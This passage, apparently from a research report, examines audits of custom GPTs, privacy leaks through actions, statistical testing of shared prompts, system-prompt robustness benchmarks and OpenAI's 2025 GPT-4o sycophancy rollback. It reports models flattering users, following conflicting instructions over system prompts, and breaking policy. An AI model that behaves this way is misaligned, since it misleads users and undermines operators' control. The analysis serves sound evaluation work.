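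The overall figure also depends on the mix of categories. With equal numbers in each, the three rates would average about 57%. If the search had found twice as many cybersecurity GPTs as GPTs in each of the other two categories, romantic and academic, the total would have been about 45% with no change in how any assistant behaved. So neither 58.7% nor 0.27% is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would run into a violation. Estimating that would require a random sample of real conversations, which only OpenAI has.

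Rodriguez and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because people can have longer conversations or make cleverer requests. That is true for what the assistants could be led to do, but it may not be true for how many GPTs OpenAI itself would say had broken its rules, because the study's broad criteria and any false alarms from the judge raise the rates.

### Violations that come from the underlying model

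To find out whether the builders were responsible, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ChatGPT running plain GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets. The results for GPT-4 were:

| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPT and the plain model got the same verdict in 93% of cases. Of the 382 sets where the custom GPT broke the rule, GPT-4 also broke it in 348, or 91%. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. So for most of these requests, ordinary ChatGPT would have given a similar reply even if the custom GPT had been deleted.

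Customization did make some difference. The 48 disagreements split 34 to 14, and if they were only random variation between runs, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The effect on the total was small, though, with the custom GPTs failing 55.5% of the sets and GPT-4 failing 52.6%.

Counting any violation also hides differences of degree. A plain model that reluctantly plays a boyfriend once and a custom GPT that declares its love in every reply both count as one failure. The researchers found that several romantic GPTs were consistently affectionate, adopted explicit romantic personas or linked to outside services selling similar chatbots. The plain models did none of this in response to comparable requests. This contrast is the researchers' main evidence that customization amplifies what the model already does. Counting the violating replies from each assistant would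 have measured the amplification better.

I would also treat the romantic category differently from the academic one. When plain ChatGPT writes an essay that a student will hand in, the problem is the same with or without a custom GPT. But OpenAI's rule on romance applies to GPTs dedicated to it, which ChatGPT isn't. A GPT named and described as a girlfriend by its builder breaks that rule even if the plain model would have said the same things. The comparison shows that the plain model will engage in romantic role-play, which makes such a GPT easy to build, but the store could still have removed it.

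Cybersecurity was the hardest to judge. One GPT gave technical advice on monitoring software when the request suggested a legitimate use or didn't mention consent, but refused when told that the person being monitored had not agreed. A network administrator and a jealous husband might ask for the same thing in the same words, so even under a well-enforced rule, the model would have to guess which requests were legitimate.

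### OpenAI's reply and the coverage in 2026

The Madrid team emailed its evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI thanked the team, expressed interest, and asked it to report each GPT through a public form. The team considered this unworkable for so many GPTs. After two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared, including some that simulated romantic partners or helped with academic cheating.

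That is a much weaker response than the 1,316 removals after GPTracker's first report. OpenAI may have handled the two reports differently. But GPTracker had reported listings that looked bad to any reader, while many of the Madrid GPTs had ordinary descriptions and failed only because of how the underlying model replied. Removing those would have punished the builders for something they couldn't easily fix.

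Access was a bigger obstacle than cost to checking more GPTs. Writing the requests and judging the replies cost $10.06 for all 782 GPTs. At that rate, checking all 755,297 in GPTracker's collection would cost about $9,700, not counting the cost of running the assistants. But ChatGPT allowed a paying user 50 messages every three hours, so one account would have needed about 26 years to check the whole collection. The Madrid team also had to automate the ChatGPT website, which it admits broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could run the same test on its own systems without facing the message limit or breaking those terms.

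The study became public in June 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues published it in the July volume of the journal *Array*. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from custom GPTs, so the comparison described a model the assistants no longer used.

Some coverage misstated the main result. La Capital's *Un estudio detectó que más de la mitad de los ChatGPT personalizados* (2026) correctly reported that 58.7% of the assistants gave at least one reply that could break the rules. But it also said that custom GPTs break them more than half the time, which would be a rate per reply. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* applies the 58.7% to custom assistants in general. The OECD's database also classifies the study as an incident in which harm occurred, although the researchers sent all the requests themselves and nobody handed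 in the essays.

OpenAI announced three months later that it was retiring custom GPTs. Its help pages describe the change as a move to plugins and do not connect it with the study.

### What assistants send to other companies

Some GPTs use custom actions to send information to services outside OpenAI. Builders who add an action must link to a privacy policy, so researchers can compare the policy with the data the action requests. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 5,286 GPTs, using data from April 2024.

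An action works like a form with named fields, such as "email" or "location". The model fills in the fields from what the user has typed and sends them. The 5,286 GPTs had 44,102 fields, and a trained classifier labeled 35% of them as personal or sensitive. About a third of those were for web addresses or the user's language, which are often harmless, and leaving them out would lower the share to 23%. The rest included 779 fields for passwords, 654 for email addresses and 98 for medical history. GPTs with fields for a résumé or its contents had been used in more than 970,000 conversations.

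The researchers found that the privacy policies of 792 GPTs (15%) fully disclosed what data the actions could send. Another 43% disclosed part of it. For 38%, the policy was missing, was inaccessible or didn't mention the relevant data. The remaining policies were not in English, so the software couldn't process them.

The 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of those 792 GPTs sent no personal data and had nothing to disclose. According to the paper's counts, more than 3,900 GPTs had at least one personal field, and only the remaining 39, about 1%, had a complete policy. However, the standard was strict. A GPT that relied on its parent company's general privacy policy counted as partial, even if a careful reader could have worked out what it collected.

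Many builders seem to have treated the policy as a formality. Hundreds of links led to Google's or GitHub's own policies, and 142 led to a Canadian government site. These enforcement failures were easy to prevent, since OpenAI could have checked automatically whether a link was related to the GPT.

Other builders misunderstood what the model would do. One asked for the user's original request and added an instruction to replace names with asterisks. Carrillo and colleagues built a test service with a similar field and instruction, and the model sent the whole request, names included. In another test, the model sent a location only when the user had typed one, and did not add one from the internet connection. They tried only three actions, so these results show what can happen but not how often. In the larger dataset, 1,831 GPTs had fields that could capture the user's side of the conversation,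 and about 0.5% of those disclosed it.

OpenAI warns users that a GPT may send relevant parts of what they type to an outside service, and that ChatGPT may ask for approval first. It says it does not audit or control how those services use or store the data, and advises people to use only GPTs whose services they trust. OpenAI therefore leaves the handling of sent data to the outside company's policy, which in many of these cases was missing or belonged to someone else. Carrillo's group recommends letting users see and edit the exact data before it is sent, which would help even when the policy is bad.

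### Companion platforms and plugins

On companion platforms, the same character can violate the rules of one site and be a normal listing on another. OpenAI bans GPTs dedicated to romance, while other companies build products around it. In March 2025, the research company Graphika reported on harmful characters on such platforms. A collection like this shows that people can find these characters, but calling one a policy gap requires comparing it with the rules of its site. Better enforcement won't help if the site has no relevant rule.

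The rules can also change while the characters stay the same. Character.AI's promises on privacy and age checks may lapse when its sale closes, so behavior that violated them before the sale could be allowed afterward.

Neither method used on the GPT Store would transfer easily to Character.AI. Many Character.AI listings contain only a line or two, which gives a judge little information to assess. Five separate requests would also miss anything that develops over weeks of conversation. A tester would have to check long conversations at several points, because behavior can get better or worse. In the long role-play tests described earlier, models refused more unsafe requests as they drifted out of character, so a character that fails at the start might pass later.

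Plugins change what outsiders can check. Because custom actions don't carry over, the connections that Carrillo's group studied will end unless builders replace them. A search like GPTracker's can't find a plugin that its owner hasn't shared, but an auditor can read all of a publicly posted skill.

Reading every file brings back the problem of counting any violation, because false alarms add up across a skill's files. If every skill in a marketplace contained 20 harmless files, a scanner that wrongly flags 2% of harmless files would mark about 33% of the skills as dangerous. An auditor would need to check a sample of the flagged files by hand before publishing that figure.

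## Turning a shared prompt into a measurement

Suppose a Reddit user reports that ChatGPT solves far more logic puzzles when the request ends with "Check every clue twice before you answer." A researcher can test this with a few hundred puzzles. This example and its numbers are invented, but the same steps work for most harmless claims about prompts.

### From a pile of posts to one claim

The researcher first saves a copy of the post, because its author may edit or delete it. The researcher also records the exact wording, the link, the date, the author's username, the product, the subscription plan and the model version. The user's screenshot shows the model's name but not its version, so the researcher writes "unknown" instead of guessing.

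The phrase comes from a collection of 1,200 posts with advice on logic puzzles, and many of the posts are copies. Researchers who work with chat logs have used quick filters for near-duplicates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) groups WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) drops any conversation whose first message contains a seven-word sequence that appears more than 100 times in the dataset.

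Neither filter suits this project. Grouping by the first 100 characters would miss copies with a new opening. Dropping common seven-word runs could remove the seven-word phrase under test if enough people had copied it. The researcher instead compares whole posts by their shared 5-grams, reads the borderline pairs, and keeps the earliest post in each group with a count of its copies. Duplicates within a single collection need removing too. About three-quarters of the exact duplicates that Li and colleagues found on GitHub were repeats inside the same repository.

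This leaves 400 distinct prompts: 300 from Reddit, 60 from GitHub and 40 from a marketplace. The researcher sorts them by venue and type, such as added phrases and full templates, and draws at random within each group, taking 20 prompts from each venue. The Reddit results must then count for 75% of any overall average, to match Reddit's share of the 400. Testing the 60 most popular prompts instead wouldn't show how good shared advice usually is, because votes and stars favor some kinds of claim over others. Choosing by stars, as Neumann and colleagues did for GitHub collections, is a reasonable way to find prompts that many people have seen.

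The clue-checking phrase is among the 60 drawn. Its author wrote that it makes the model "way better at logic", a claim no result could disprove. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* distinguishes prompt science, which makes falsifiable claims, from prompt engineering, which only looks for a prompt that works. A falsifiable version of the claim about logic is that adding the phrase to a grid puzzle with one solution raises the share of first answers that a named model version gets right. The researcher also decides in advance that a gain of less than five percentage points is too small to matter.

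### The setting and the controls

Nobody outside OpenAI can fully rebuild the original chat. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies, and none of the seven that offered both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. The researcher therefore runs the main test through the API on a dated version, and the result applies to that version. A small trial in the app, with memory and custom instructions off and a new chat for each puzzle, can show whether the effect looks similar there.

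Comparing the phrase with no phrase shows whether adding it helps, but not why. Any extra sentence makes the request longer and might change the answer. A second control therefore adds a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "This puzzle comes from a printed collection."

Choosing a neutral sentence takes some care. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false patterns with a control reminder of about the same length, which asked for a clear, properly formatted choice. Both changed the model's internal activity related to instructions and structure, but only the first substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning. A request for a clear answer can still affect accuracy, so a plain fact about the puzzle is a safer choice for the logic test.

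A single neutral sentence might also have an odd effect, so *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used six versions of its long control prompt. The shared phrase also needs to be tested in several wordings. *SyPS* (2026), which studies how wording affects flattery, compares some of its prompts with two paraphrases to see whether the effect keeps the same direction. If a paraphrase such as "Go over each clue again before answering" does nothing, the Reddit user may have found a lucky wording rather than a general benefit from checking clues.

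### How many trials

Suppose the model solves 50% of puzzles without the phrase and 60% with it. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, which is the test's power, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. If every trial uses a different puzzle, the number needed in each arm (each version of the request) is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

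Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A more exact formula gives 388, so the researcher needs about 390 independent trials per arm. Someone who tries ten puzzles each way has about a 7% chance of detecting the same gap. Detecting a gap of five points, from 50% to 55%, takes about 1,560 trials per arm.

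Using the same puzzles in both arms can lower these numbers. With different puzzles, one arm may happen to get the easier ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that comparing the arms question by question reduces the uncertainty whenever the same questions tend to be easy or hard in both.

Suppose the model gets 40% of the puzzles right both with and without the phrase, 30% wrong both times, 20% right only with the phrase, and 10% right only without it. The success rates are still 60% and 50%, but the phrase changes the result on only 30% of puzzles. The 0.49 in the formula becomes 0.30 − 0.10², or 0.29, and the researcher needs only about 230 puzzles, each asked both ways. If the results with and without the phrase were unrelated, they would differ on 50% of puzzles, and pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

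Asking the same puzzle again is less informative than adding a new one. Ten runs of 39 puzzles produce 390 answers, but if the model's chances of solving the puzzles are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those answers measure its overall accuracy only about as well as 98 answers to different puzzles. Repeats still reduce the effect of random variation between runs. With the same spread of difficulty, Miller calculates that two runs per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

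Turning down the temperature makes a model's answers steadier, but the test then measures the model at a setting that few users have. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at the normal setting may get it right every time at a temperature of zero.

Related puzzles cause a similar problem to repeats. On a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. Evaluators still often neglect this kind of problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the researcher makes ten puzzles from one template by changing the names, the analysis should treat them as a group.

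Testing many phrases also makes false positives likely. If all 60 were useless, about three would still pass a test at the 5% level, so any phrase that passes the first test needs a second one on new puzzles. Published model rankings have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzes a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

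### Checking the judge and reading the result

A program can grade puzzle answers if the model puts them in a fixed place. But asking for a fixed format might change the model's accuracy, so the researcher lets it answer freely and uses another model as a judge. To check the judge, a person then labels 200 answers, 100 from the arm with the phrase and 100 from the arm without it, without knowing which arm each answer came from. The 40 labels in the Madrid study would be too few to compare the judge's mistakes in the two arms.

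That comparison matters more than overall agreement. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% in both arms, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If the judge also accepts 2% of wrong answers without the phrase and 10% with it, perhaps because the phrase makes them sound more careful, the measured scores will be 51% and 55%. The phrase will seem to add four points even though it doesn't change accuracy.

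The researcher asks 400 grid puzzles four times in each arm, mixing the arms so that a change in the model partway through would affect them all. The same test then goes to a set of seating puzzles that played no part in choosing the phrase or adjusting the judge, and to a later model. These are the invented results:

| Request | Grid puzzles | New seating puzzles | Grid puzzles, later model |
|---|---|---|---|
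| Puzzle alone | 50% | 54% | 92% |
| With neutral sentence | 57% | 60% | 93% |
| With shared phrase | 59% | 61% | 92% |

On the grid puzzles, adding the phrase raises the score by nine points over the puzzle alone, with a 95% range of about 5 to 13, so the Reddit user was right that it helped. But the score is only two points higher than with the neutral sentence, with a range of about −1 to 5, so most of the gain came from adding any sentence. The seating puzzles show the same pattern. The later model solves nearly all the puzzles, so we would need harder ones to find out whether the phrase still helps.

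### Tests built from real assistants

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used shared prompts on a larger scale to test how reliably models follow a system prompt when a user asks for something else. The researchers took extracted GPT Store prompts from two public collections and added prompts that users had shared on HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. Because the researchers supplied the prompts to the models, small extraction errors mattered less than they would in a study of what the original builders wrote.

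The team chose 651 assistants from the GPT Store collections, leaving out those it couldn't imitate outside ChatGPT because they needed uploaded files or custom connections to other services. It then added the HuggingChat prompts and removed partial duplicates and any prompts that were very long, obscene or not in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed each remaining prompt's guardrails, which the paper defines as instructions with a clear pass or fail, such as "Respond only in English" but not "be funny". The prompts averaged 5.1 guardrails each.

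Mu and colleagues kept 1,850 prompts for training models and set aside 14 for testing. They edited the 14 for clarity and added a rule to stay on task. From these they made two sets of tests:

- The 239 handwritten tests contain user messages that either fit the system prompt or conflict with it. In one, an assistant that writes only sales emails receives a request to email Apple's chief executive about canceling a subscription. About half of the tests add a list of banned words.
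- The 504 distractor tests fill the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role play, to see whether the model forgets its instructions.

GPT-4o judged the replies, using instructions written for each system prompt. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 94% of 134 replies, so its true agreement rate is probably between about 89% and 97%.

| Model | Handwritten tests passed | Distractor tests passed |
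|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, did better on the distractor tests than their companies' ordinary chat models. R1 did no better than V3 on the handwritten tests, so reasoning seems to have helped it remember its instructions more than refuse conflicting requests.

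Training on realistic examples also helped. Llama 3 8B passed 38.9% of the handwritten tests after ordinary chat training. It passed 64.9% after training on better data, including conversations built from the shared prompts, and further training on pairs of good and bad replies.

In a separate stress test, the team tested a real adventure-game prompt with between one and 20 simple if-then rules. Every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the user messages didn't conflict with them. Small error rates compound, as they do in multi-step arithmetic. A model that followed each rule 90% of the time would follow all 20 only about 12% of the time.

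The ranges around the scores are probably too narrow. Mu and colleagues give GPT-4o a 95% range of 59.0% to 71.1% on the handwritten tests, which is about the range we would get if all 239 tests were unrelated. But the tests share only 14 system prompts, so the score is a much less certain estimate of how GPT-4o would handle a new prompt.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) cites Mu's tests among related benchmarks and points out that in realistic conversations, a rule and the request that conflicts with it may be many messages apart.

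*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 newer model configurations five times each. When users' requests conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt an average of 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The models passed 96.6% of the requests that had no conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflicts rather than an inability to do the tasks. Compliance was lower, at 69.6%, when the conflicting instruction came from text that a tool had returned.

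These scores are better than Mu's, but they come from a different test. McCauley and colleagues generated their scenarios from templates instead of using shared prompts, and they weighted the categories differently. Their results also show how a scoring rule can change the apparent effect of a prompt. Telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal then lowered it to 85.0%, but models in that condition also had to use the script to pass, so the drop doesn't show that they broke the original rule more often.

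### How results go out of date

A model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that the API name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases over 19 months. Only two of the nine companies published a full list of which dated version each general name pointed to.

Unannounced changes are harder to find. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a system that requested a single token from each of 189 API services every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities the models gave. It detected 37 changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities, so this result doesn't show that closed models change less. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheaper way to monitor services without access to the model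 and reports results from 131 of them.

A detected change may have no effect on logic puzzles, but it is a reason to retest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that silent updates often make existing prompts less effective, and that a model can get worse on particular questions while its average score improves. The researcher could rerun 50 of the puzzles every month, after first running them twice on the same day to see how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed.

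Once a developer retires a model, nobody can exactly repeat a test run on it. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) studied 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. About 42% of the mentions were of models that developers had retired by publication or would retire within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version and, for work that must stay repeatable, using a model with public weights and archiving a copy.

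Public test questions can also end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this by giving base models, which have not yet had chat training, a few solved questions and letting them continue. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions word for word, along with their answers, though neither were in its input. Counting all of those questions as wrong lowered its score from 91% to 17%. The drop probably overstates the effect of the leak, since the model might have solved some of them anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 0.8% of the same test.

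Another way to check whether a model has already seen the questions is to change them. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when testers altered the requirements or starting code. The altered tasks may have been somewhat harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model had seen the originals. For the logic study, the researcher should keep some puzzles unpublished and write new ones for each later model.

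Shared prompts can become training material. As *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) notes, developers trained the chatbot Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to ShareGPT. If enough posted conversations include the clue-checking phrase, it could become unnecessary, as "think step by step" largely did.

### Consent, credit and withholding

People who post a prompt on Reddit have made it public, but they may not expect to appear in a study. Researchers who collect thousands of posts can rarely ask every poster for permission. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, used only characters that anyone could open without an account. It quoted only those listed as public and left unlisted ones out of the dataset it would share with approved researchers.

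Whole conversations need more protection than reusable phrases because people discuss their health, work and families in them. *ShareChat* (2025) collected chats that users had published through sharing links. Its researchers had ethics board approval, removed personal details automatically, and checked the results by hand and with a model. Automatic removal isn't enough by itself. WildChat's users agreed twice to the release of their conversations, and its creators tried to remove personal details. Later studies still found sensitive information in the conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

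Donated data gives people more control. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users gave explicit consent and received $5 for donating their conversations and smaller payments for other data. The researchers don't share the data with third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors but prevents other researchers from checking the analysis against the original chats.

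Crediting people can also conflict with their privacy. *PEDAL* (2026) proposes an archive of educational prompts that gives each one a permanent identifier, a version history and evidence of how well it works. This would help authors get credit and help researchers cite the exact wording they tested. But a permanent record doesn't suit someone who later wants to delete a post about a companion or a mental health problem. Even without a username, readers may be able to find the author by searching for an exact quotation. The logic researcher can ask the Reddit user whether they want to be named, but researchers studying grief posts should usually paraphrase them.

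Terms of service may restrict the testing itself. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies limited benchmarking. Cohere prohibited it explicitly, while the other five had broader rules about competing products that might cover it. An academic test of a logic phrase seems unlikely to count as competition, but the wording can leave researchers unsure. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, on conditions such as being open about methods and notifying the company. Until such protection exists, researchers should read the terms before they start and ask permission if a planned test might break them.

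A researcher should withhold a prompt if its main use is to defeat safeguards, or if it contains passwords or private information. The report can still describe the type of behavior, the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate. The researcher should send the full text to the developer so that it can fix the problem. A second research team can rerun the test if it agrees not to publish the prompt. For an extracted system prompt, it may be enough to quote the one line whose effect the researcher measured.

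## How developers respond to public findings

A developer can do much more with a public post than the person who wrote it. Staff can search the company's logs to see how often the behavior happens, look through the training records for its cause, and then change the model. They usually edit the system prompt first, because that takes minutes and retraining takes longer. Adding a test for the behavior gives them a better chance of catching it in the next model. OpenAI's goblin investigation took months to get through these steps, but in April 2025 the company went from release to first fix in four days.

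### The flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, from April 24 to 25. People soon noticed that the new version praised almost anything. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) highlights a Reddit post about a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT had called the idea genius and, according to the post's title, told the user to invest $30,000. The user included the prompt so readers could try it themselves.

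VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

These examples showed that something was wrong but not how often it happened, though OpenAI had the data to find out. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and had seen by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much the public posts contributed to the decision.

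### What the tests missed

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update on subjects such as math, coding and personality, and separate tests on safety. Experienced staff also chatted with the model to see whether it felt right. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the automated and A/B results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

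A larger A/B test might not have helped, because it would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people enjoy encouragement, not of whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and sell candles may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up that afternoon, months before finding out how the decision turns out.

The company had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that scored the model's answers during the update's training. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

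A made-up example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and popularity the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher once quality's weight falls below two-thirds, and at 60% it leads 0.72 to 0.68. If quality starts at 100% and two changes each cut its weight by 20 percentage points, either change would pass if tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

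OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish the weights. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

The behavior violated OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

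### A first fix that looked like an explanation

When OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin announced a change to GPT-4o's system prompt, he said the original version had had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets extracted copies of the two versions side by side. In the old version, OpenAI told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told it to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

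OpenAI denied that the old line about vibes had caused the problem, and described the new prompt as a stopgap while it restored the old model. Willison had written on April 30 that he would believe the line was the cause until OpenAI denied it. Other people reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, pointed out that the April update had changed the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, as well as its prompt.

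The instruction to "match the user's vibe" was there before the flattery began, so it can't by itself explain the change. It may still have made the flattery worse, since a model that already leans toward praise might respond to that line with more of it. Running the updated model with and without the line would have settled the question, but OpenAI didn't report such a test, and by Tuesday ordinary users were back on the old model.

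### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29 and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised more testing and more control for users, including a choice of default personalities. One personality OpenAI later offered, Nerdy, turned out to be the source of the goblin references.

The longer account on May 2 went into how the company decides on a release. OpenAI said it would:

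- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- give more weight to what expert testers say
- announce small updates too, and list their known limitations

Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they usually can't check the first, because OpenAI may never disclose a launch it blocked over a tester's unease. They can see launches that went ahead, such as GPT-5.5, which reached Codex users with a habit that staff already knew about and a line in the prompt to suppress it.

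### Who publishes system prompts

The April comparison was possible only because somebody had saved an extracted copy of the old prompt. If the prompt's history had been published, anyone could have checked when the line about vibes first appeared. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared how eight developers disclose their prompts. The table combines its findings with later information about the first three developers.

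| Developer | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps | Tool descriptions, and the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok assistant and its bot on X | In July 2025, the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts |
| OpenAI | Instructions for the Codex command-line tool | ChatGPT's prompts |
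| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No prompts for their leading models, as of November 2025 | Everything |

Anthropic's archive is the easiest to use for research. Willison (2026) found in September that the company had given each model its own page. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026. Neumann and colleagues used this history to show that within months Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content of both kinds.

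xAI's prompts were still public on GitHub in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with regularly releasing the full text, but people updated the repository by hand in July 2025, which left room for the published and running versions to differ. Willison suggested having the system update it automatically whenever xAI changed a live prompt. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, so he evidently didn't count xAI's repository.

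OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts, but it doesn't seem to guard all of them closely. When it launched a study mode in July 2025, Willison got the same instructions in several attempts and concluded that the company mostly wasn't trying to hide them. Coding tools tend to be more open because developers often release the whole program. Mistral, which wasn't in the institute's comparison, put the main prompts for its Vibe coding agent in separate files that are easy to read.

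Regulators may see more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each covered model. They send the report to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish it in full.

### Arguments for secrecy and for publication

Companies that keep their prompts secret worry that a rival can copy months of careful wording in a few seconds. Some coding assistants already share long passages with Cline's public prompt.

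*Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* (Willison, 2024) quotes Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of Vercel, which makes the app-building assistant v0. Ubl said the company was "paranoid" at first and built complicated processing to protect its prompt, but later abandoned the effort completely. He compared a prompt without Vercel's tests, models and interface to a broken chip-making machine without a manual. The prompt had already leaked by then, so there was little left to protect, but his argument makes sense for a product like v0. It is weaker for a simple custom assistant, whose instructions may be most of what its builder made.

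The other worry is that someone who knows exactly how a company has worded its restrictions may find it easier to get around them. Determined attackers can often extract a prompt anyway, so secrecy is more of an obstacle to ordinary users and careful researchers. But some lines lose their value once public, such as a list of the signs a bank's chatbot uses to spot a scammer. A company could withhold those lines and mark where it has removed text, so readers would at least know the copy is incomplete.

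Publishing prompts lets people hold a company to its word. If a hotel chain publishes its chatbot's instructions, guests can see whether the chain tells the bot to push suites. Researchers can also cite a dated text and run it with one instruction removed, without first checking that somebody's copy is accurate. Both benefits are possible even if few people read the prompts, because Breunig and Willison compare versions and explain the changes to everybody else.

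There was little evidence of what users want until Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 of them. In the survey, 68% definitely wanted to know something about the system prompts of the products they use, and another 21% said it depended on the situation, such as whether they were asking for medical or legal advice. Many also saw reasons for secrecy, with 73% considering security risks a valid concern and 57% saying the same of misuse.

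Participants disagreed about how much of the prompt they wanted to see. When asked what a company should show them, they chose the full prompt 27% of the time and a summary 23%. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. One participant wasn't confident about how their changes would affect the answers.

Of the 109 people surveyed, 89% wanted some transparency. Even if the sample were random, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 94%. All the participants spoke English, and they had just read an explanation of system prompts with real examples, which may have made the subject seem more important. The survey also didn't ask whether they would read the information if it were disclosed. Still, these problems would have to be severe for only a minority of users to want transparency.

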